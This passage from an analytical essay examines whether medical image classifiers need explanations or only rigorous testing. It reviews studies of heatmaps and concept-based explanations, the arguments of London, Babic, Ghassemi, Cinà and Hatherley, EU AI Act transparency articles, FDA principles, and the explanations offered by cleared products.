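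In their review, Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations based on examples or concepts look more promising than heatmaps. They suggest that these make clinicians compare alternatives instead of passively looking at a highlighted region. They cite three small studies of prostate MRI. Radiologists rated heatmap-style explanations poorly and did not detect lesions more accurately with them, while explanations based on concepts improved both understanding and scoring. But the concept study had only seven readers and a different design from the others. The review's strongest evidence for examples is the GANterfactual experiment, which can't show how clinicians would respond.

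However, the review also reports that explanations made six clinicians more confident in a system's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. The system explained its predictions with concept scores and prototypes, which belong to the two categories that Ud Din and colleagues favour, but they discuss the result under heatmaps and similar methods.

Eye tracking suggests that doctors may miss wrong advice even when they have an explanation, because they may have no reason to look at the explanation closely. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the AI. With explanations, they averaged 22.7 stops when they disagreed and 16.7 when they agreed. The disagreement may have been either a cause or a result of looking harder. Another eye-tracking study, which Ud Din and colleagues cite, found that physicians paid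 no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

Doctors might learn over time which alerts to doubt. Heatmaps might help radiologists learn this sooner, or might lead them to stop checking the alerts. None of the 51 studies followed clinicians long enough to find out.

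## Should medicine require explanations or rely on testing?

If explanations often fail to improve diagnosis, regulators could stop asking for them and judge classifiers by testing alone. The philosopher Alex John London argued for this in 2019. Grote calls this position reliabilism and describes the reasoning behind it as an argument from consistency, because it holds machine learning models to the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

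### Aspirin, lithium and the case for testing

London starts with the expectation that experts can explain their decisions. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will hold, because engineers know enough about materials and forces to calculate the loads. People expect the same of doctors, but doctors understand far less about the causes they deal with. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

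Medical theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because the treated group had more cancer and more deaths than the control group. London concludes that careful testing is often better evidence than a good explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is proof of some compensating benefit, because choosing a less accurate model puts patients at risk.

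His examples show that doctors can use a treatment safely without an explanation, and that a plausible explanation can be wrong. But an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, while a classifier's input changes with the scanner, the staff and the local routine for chest drains. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) give this difference as one reason to supervise AI more closely than other interventions.

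London proposes more demanding testing. Regulators would approve each system for a specific task, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test it on data from varied settings and look for circumstances in which it fails. They would then compare it with standard care in prospective trials that measure outcomes important to patients, and hospitals would keep checking it afterwards. For example, a regulator might approve the pneumothorax classifier for finding untreated pneumothoraces in emergency patients, but only after tests on patients without drains.

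Few products have undergone testing like this. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) notes that the FDA had cleared most AI-based devices through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which usually doesn't require a clinical trial.

### Another reading of the asthma patients

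London denies that the pneumonia case shows a need for interpretability. The models estimated the risk of death under hospitals' usual care, and asthma patients did have a lower risk under that care. A hospital could have used such a model to find patients who needed more than the usual care. The danger came from using it to decide whom to send home. London thinks the lesson is to work out which decisions the data can support, test the model on those decisions, and use it only for them.

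He is right that the model was accurate about the question its data could answer. But the researchers discovered the mismatch only by reading a rule. A prospective trial might have exposed it too, but only after some asthma patients had gone home without treatment. Cinà and colleagues similarly suggest that explanations could help developers discard implausible models before a trial begins. Reading a model would then be useful before testing it, even for someone who accepts London's view that testing should decide whether hospitals use the model.

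### A false sense of understanding

Babic and colleagues object to a rule that would require post-hoc explanations. They describe these explanations as the work of a second algorithm that imitates the black box with a simpler function. The reasons this algorithm gives may have no causal connection to the black box's prediction. Babic and colleagues say a doctor who reads them gets "ersatz understanding", the false impression that she understands the classifier better than before. They have no general objection to inherently interpretable models, the alternative that Rudin recommends.

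They expect such explanations to be a poor basis for accountability. An investigator who relied on one after a missed pneumothorax could end up studying a rationale unrelated to the mistake. Many products also combine several black boxes, so the investigator would have to piece together several partial explanations. If regulators allowed only models that a simpler function could imitate closely, developers might have to give up the complex models that work best on images.

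This account of post-hoc explanations fits LIME better than Grad-CAM, which calculates its heatmap from the network itself. Grad-CAM's heatmaps can still mislead, so the worry about false understanding applies to them too. But a rule requiring explanations would reduce accuracy only if it set a minimum standard of fidelity. A rule that merely required some explanation would let developers use any model, and would probably produce many unfaithful heatmaps.

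Babic and colleagues make two exceptions. Researchers can use post-hoc explanations to generate hypotheses or improve a system, because they will test what they find. And when a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one, fairness may require it to publish its rules in advance. Babic and colleagues would then choose an inherently interpretable model even if it were less accurate.

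Babic and colleagues also suggest letting users ask for the model's output on altered inputs, as an alternative to explainability. If an X-ray scored 0.9, a radiologist could paint out the chest drain and see whether the score changed. But the second score is itself an explanation in the broad sense. It is also more trustworthy than an explanation from an imitation of the model, because it comes from the model itself.

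### Does an explanation have to be faithful to be useful?

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that post-hoc explanations can be useful even though they only approximate what a model does. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and people rely on experts whose explanations don't describe how they reached their judgments.

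Their main evidence is a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Radiologists who had heatmaps as well as the AI's predictions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who had only the predictions. The radiologists with heatmaps were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations helped users predict how changing a model's input would change its output.

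Hatherley and colleagues also cite contrary results. In one study, people working with an AI did worse with explanations than without them, and in another, explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones. A more recent study of skin lesion diagnosis in *Nature Medicine*, reported by Digital Health Insights (2026), suggests that explanations sometimes do more harm than good. So it is well supported that unfaithful explanations can help, but a hospital still has little basis for predicting whether a particular one will. Hatherley and colleagues recommend precautions such as making doctors record their own diagnosis, or wait 30 seconds, before they see the AI's advice.

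The comparison with scientific models also has a weakness. A physicist who ignores friction usually knows when it will matter, whereas a radiologist may not know when an unfaithful explanation will mislead her.

In one of the paper's examples, a manager turns down a proposal and says there is no money for it, when he really wants to protect his own position. Lack of money is a good reason to refuse, but he will still refuse if the money arrives. Similarly, a written explanation that mentions the lung edge may justify today's diagnosis, but a classifier that responds to drains will give the same diagnosis after the edge has gone.

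Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining post-hoc explanations with "institutional explanations", which cover how a company designed its system, what it did to avoid bias and how it worked with the system's intended users. They would add information about reliability, training data and known weaknesses. A doctor could use much of this to justify relying on the classifier without knowing how the network works internally. London's testing would also produce this kind of information.

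### Explanations for a single patient

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to create trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when doctors use them for individual patients. They advise against making explainability a condition of clinical use and recommend thorough validation, on both the developers' own data and data from elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve these aims. Oakden-Rayner's work on chest drains, for example, exposed the problem without any explanation method.

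As Cinà and colleagues describe it, the argument is that doctors often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for one patient, so they fall back on intuition. But *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a seminar Ghassemi gave in 2020, describes her as wanting auditors to use explanations to find a model's flaws and biases. In her view, doctors instead need to know when the model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data came from a different population.

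Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to certain kinds of data. Each input in a health record has a plain meaning. If an explanation singles out a patient's glucose and body mass index, a doctor can consider whether these are sensible grounds for the prediction. She may also notice that the model has treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless. A pixel has no such meaning, so when a heatmap covers a kidney, the doctor can't tell whether the network identified it as a kidney.

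For image classifiers, this reply concedes most of what Ghassemi and colleagues claim. It gives more support to concept bottleneck models, whose findings resemble entries in a health record, if those findings mean what their names suggest.

### Can testing keep doctors in control?

Cinà and colleagues call the choice between testing and explanation a false dichotomy, because medicine can have both. They regard thorough testing as essential, but note that trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients and can quickly become outdated, while AI can spread to many hospitals very fast. Doctors who can see the reasons for a model's output may notice and report faults that the trial missed. Cinà and colleagues fear that without explanations, doctors will become "mere executors" of interventions that others have shown to be effective, which they describe as a loss of control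 that testing alone cannot prevent.

They also reject the comparison with drugs. Any patient can swallow an aspirin, but only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because hospitals want operators who can deal with its failures. This is a good argument for training doctors in how a classifier fails, but a weaker one for explaining each prediction, since a radiographer doesn't need the machine to explain each image.

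Whether explanations help doctors notice faults depends on what doctors do in practice. A hospital can look for faults without explanations by comparing the classifier's alerts with the final diagnoses every month. Explanations would add to this only if they revealed faults that the comparison missed, or revealed faults sooner. So far, experiments in which doctors received wrong advice give little reason to expect this from heatmaps.

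The concern about control is partly moral, so experiments can't settle whether doctors should do more than carry out a model's decisions. But they can show whether an explanation gives a doctor any control. If a heatmap makes her accept a wrong score, she has less control than she would without it, although she may feel she has more.

The two sides are closer on policy than their papers' titles suggest. Cinà and colleagues think the field may not be mature enough for hard requirements. They would let manufacturers choose whether and how to use explanation methods, but require them to justify their choice. Ghassemi and colleagues could accept that without giving up their objection to compulsory explanations. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes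 that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### Could a less accurate classifier be better for patients?

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) disagree with London in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. They argue that always preferring the most accurate black box could also be a "lethal prejudice", to use London's phrase, because a classifier helps patients only through what doctors do with its output. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. Experts and people who find the program opaque are especially prone to it.

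A simple formula shows how this could matter. Suppose doctors adopt the classifier's answer for a share u of patients and rely on their own judgment for the rest. If a is the classifier's accuracy and d is the doctors' own, then:

overall accuracy = u × a + (1 − u) × d

An interpretable model can lead to more correct diagnoses than a more accurate black box if doctors adopt its answers more often. In an invented example, doctors working alone read 85% of X-rays correctly. If they adopt 40% of the answers from a black box that is 95% accurate and use their own judgment otherwise, their overall accuracy is 0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 85% = 89.0%. If they adopt 80% of the answers from an interpretable model that is 92% accurate, it is 0.80 × 92% + 0.20 × 85% = 90.6%. The black box would give the better result if doctors adopted more than 56% of its answers. The calculation assumes that doctors are as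 likely to adopt a wrong answer as a right one.

Doctors may not avoid black boxes this much. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that in Ghassemi's research, experts rated advice as less reliable when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much as when they thought it came from a person. If doctors distrust black boxes but follow them anyway, the interpretable model loses its advantage. A hospital might also persuade doctors to use an accurate black box by showing them good test results from their own patients.

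Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard also argue, without relying on aversion, that some clinicians don't need the AI to be as accurate as possible. In an earlier study they cite, one pathologist wanted the program only to point out suspicious areas, and said it didn't "have to be very accurate" because the pathologist would interpret those areas anyway. Such a user might reasonably give up some accuracy to know why the program had marked an area. Other doctors in the study wanted the most accurate system available.

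### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Each argument combines a claim about what happens in practice with a judgment about what matters.

| Source | Empirical premise | Value judgment |
|---|---|---|
| London | Testing is a better guide to what works than theories about mechanisms | Patients care most about whether a tool works |
| Babic and colleagues | Post-hoc explanations tend to mislead users | Accuracy comes first in diagnosis, fair procedure in rationing |
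| Ghassemi and colleagues | Current explanations don't help doctors judge single predictions | Safety should not depend on methods that may fail |
| Cinà and colleagues | Doctors who see reasons will catch faults that testing misses | People should keep control of medical decisions |
| Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring | Approximate explanations can improve decisions | Machine explanations need not meet a higher standard than human ones |
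| Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard | Opacity can cancel out the benefit of greater accuracy | Health outcomes matter more than technical accuracy |

London makes nearly the same value judgment as Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, so evidence could largely settle their dispute. Researchers could randomly assign some emergency departments to use a black-box model and others to use a less accurate interpretable model, then compare how many pneumothoraces went untreated. If the black-box model did better, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard's 2023 paper would give no reason to reject it for that task.

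Clinical trials can't settle what a hospital owes a patient who is denied a dialysis machine. Even if allocating the machines with a black-box model saved more lives, the patient might be entitled to know the rule that excluded him and to challenge it. That would require an explanation that met Lipton's conditions for contesting a decision.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act treats most image classifiers that count as medical devices as high-risk. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). The deployer of a pneumothorax classifier would normally be the hospital. The European Commission's *Article 13* page adds that the system must come with clear instructions covering its intended purpose, accuracy, robustness and limitations.

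On a narrow reading, a hospital can interpret a score of 0.9 if it knows whether the scores are calibrated, where the manufacturer set the threshold, and how often alerts are right among patients like its own. A good manual could explain all this. On a broader reading, the hospital would also need to know why a particular X-ray scored 0.9.

The text fits the narrow reading better. It refers to interpreting the output, not the model, and it calls for an "appropriate type and degree of transparency" instead of setting one standard for every system. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, also requires manufacturers to describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", which would make little sense if every system had to provide explanations. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* says that explainability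 techniques contribute to compliance, which is consistent with treating them as one option among several.

The narrow reading is not certain to prevail, because Article 14 also requires that human overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, and no court has yet applied either article to a medical device. But neither reading would require transparency in Lipton's sense, so a manufacturer could comply without making its classifier simulatable or decomposable, or proving anything about its training.

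Article 86, as adopted in 2024, entitles people affected by a decision to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes systems that triage emergency patients or help public authorities decide who is eligible for health services. A diagnostic classifier that is high-risk only because it is a medical device falls under Annex I instead, so the man with the chest drain would have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of the score of 0.9. Even a patient whom the article covers would be entitled only to an explanation of the decision and the AI's role in it, which the hospital could probably give without describing the network's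 calculations.

The high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists medical devices among these products and says their previous deadline was 2 August 2027.

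The rules may change again before then. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making medical device law the main framework for such products. In *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), written before the Omnibus became law, Taylor Wessing expected the coming revision of the device regulations to determine how the two sets of rules would fit together. If the Commission's proposal succeeds, Article 13 may affect medical classifiers less directly, or not at all.

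### What American regulators ask for

In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published nonbinding guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. They define transparency as how well appropriate information about a device reaches the people who need it. That information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning how it reached a result. A manufacturer can therefore follow the principles without being able to explain individual scores. In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also recommended telling users about a model's inputs, outputs, performance and known limitations.

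American law gives some weight to whether doctors can check how a program reaches its recommendations. Congress has exempted certain decision-support software from device regulation if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. But the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so adding an explanation to a pneumothorax classifier would not exempt it.

### What products on the market show

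In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2023) examined the FDA's published summaries for AI products that help interpret medical images. They found 140 clearances between January 2016 and October 2023, covering 104 different products. Triage products, which flag urgent cases so that a doctor reads them sooner, made up 59% of the total. Another 19% marked the location of possible lesions. The rest supported diagnosis, combined detection with diagnosis or, for one application only, interpreted images without a doctor.

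The largest group of products gave no explanation, mainly because triage products are not allowed to mark findings on the image, so the doctor usually sees only whether the program has flagged the case. Among products that offered an explanation, most showed where the finding was, for example with a box or a heatmap. Five described the finding in words, five gave measurements, one showed similar cases, and none used counterfactual images.

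Even these figures may overstate how much products explain. McNamara and colleagues count a box around a lesion as an explanation, but for a product that detects lesions, the box is the prediction. They relied mainly on manufacturers' summaries, which may not describe everything the products show on screen. Their count does not include products cleared since October 2023.

The lack of explanations may matter less for triage than it seems, because a doctor still reads every image. The greater danger is that the program fails to flag an urgent case. If a patient with a collapsed lung and no drain gets a low score, his X-ray stays in its usual place in the queue while flagged cases move ahead of it. Explanations attached to the flagged cases would not help him, because his was not flagged. The manufacturer could measure how often this happens by testing the product on patients who have not yet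 been treated.
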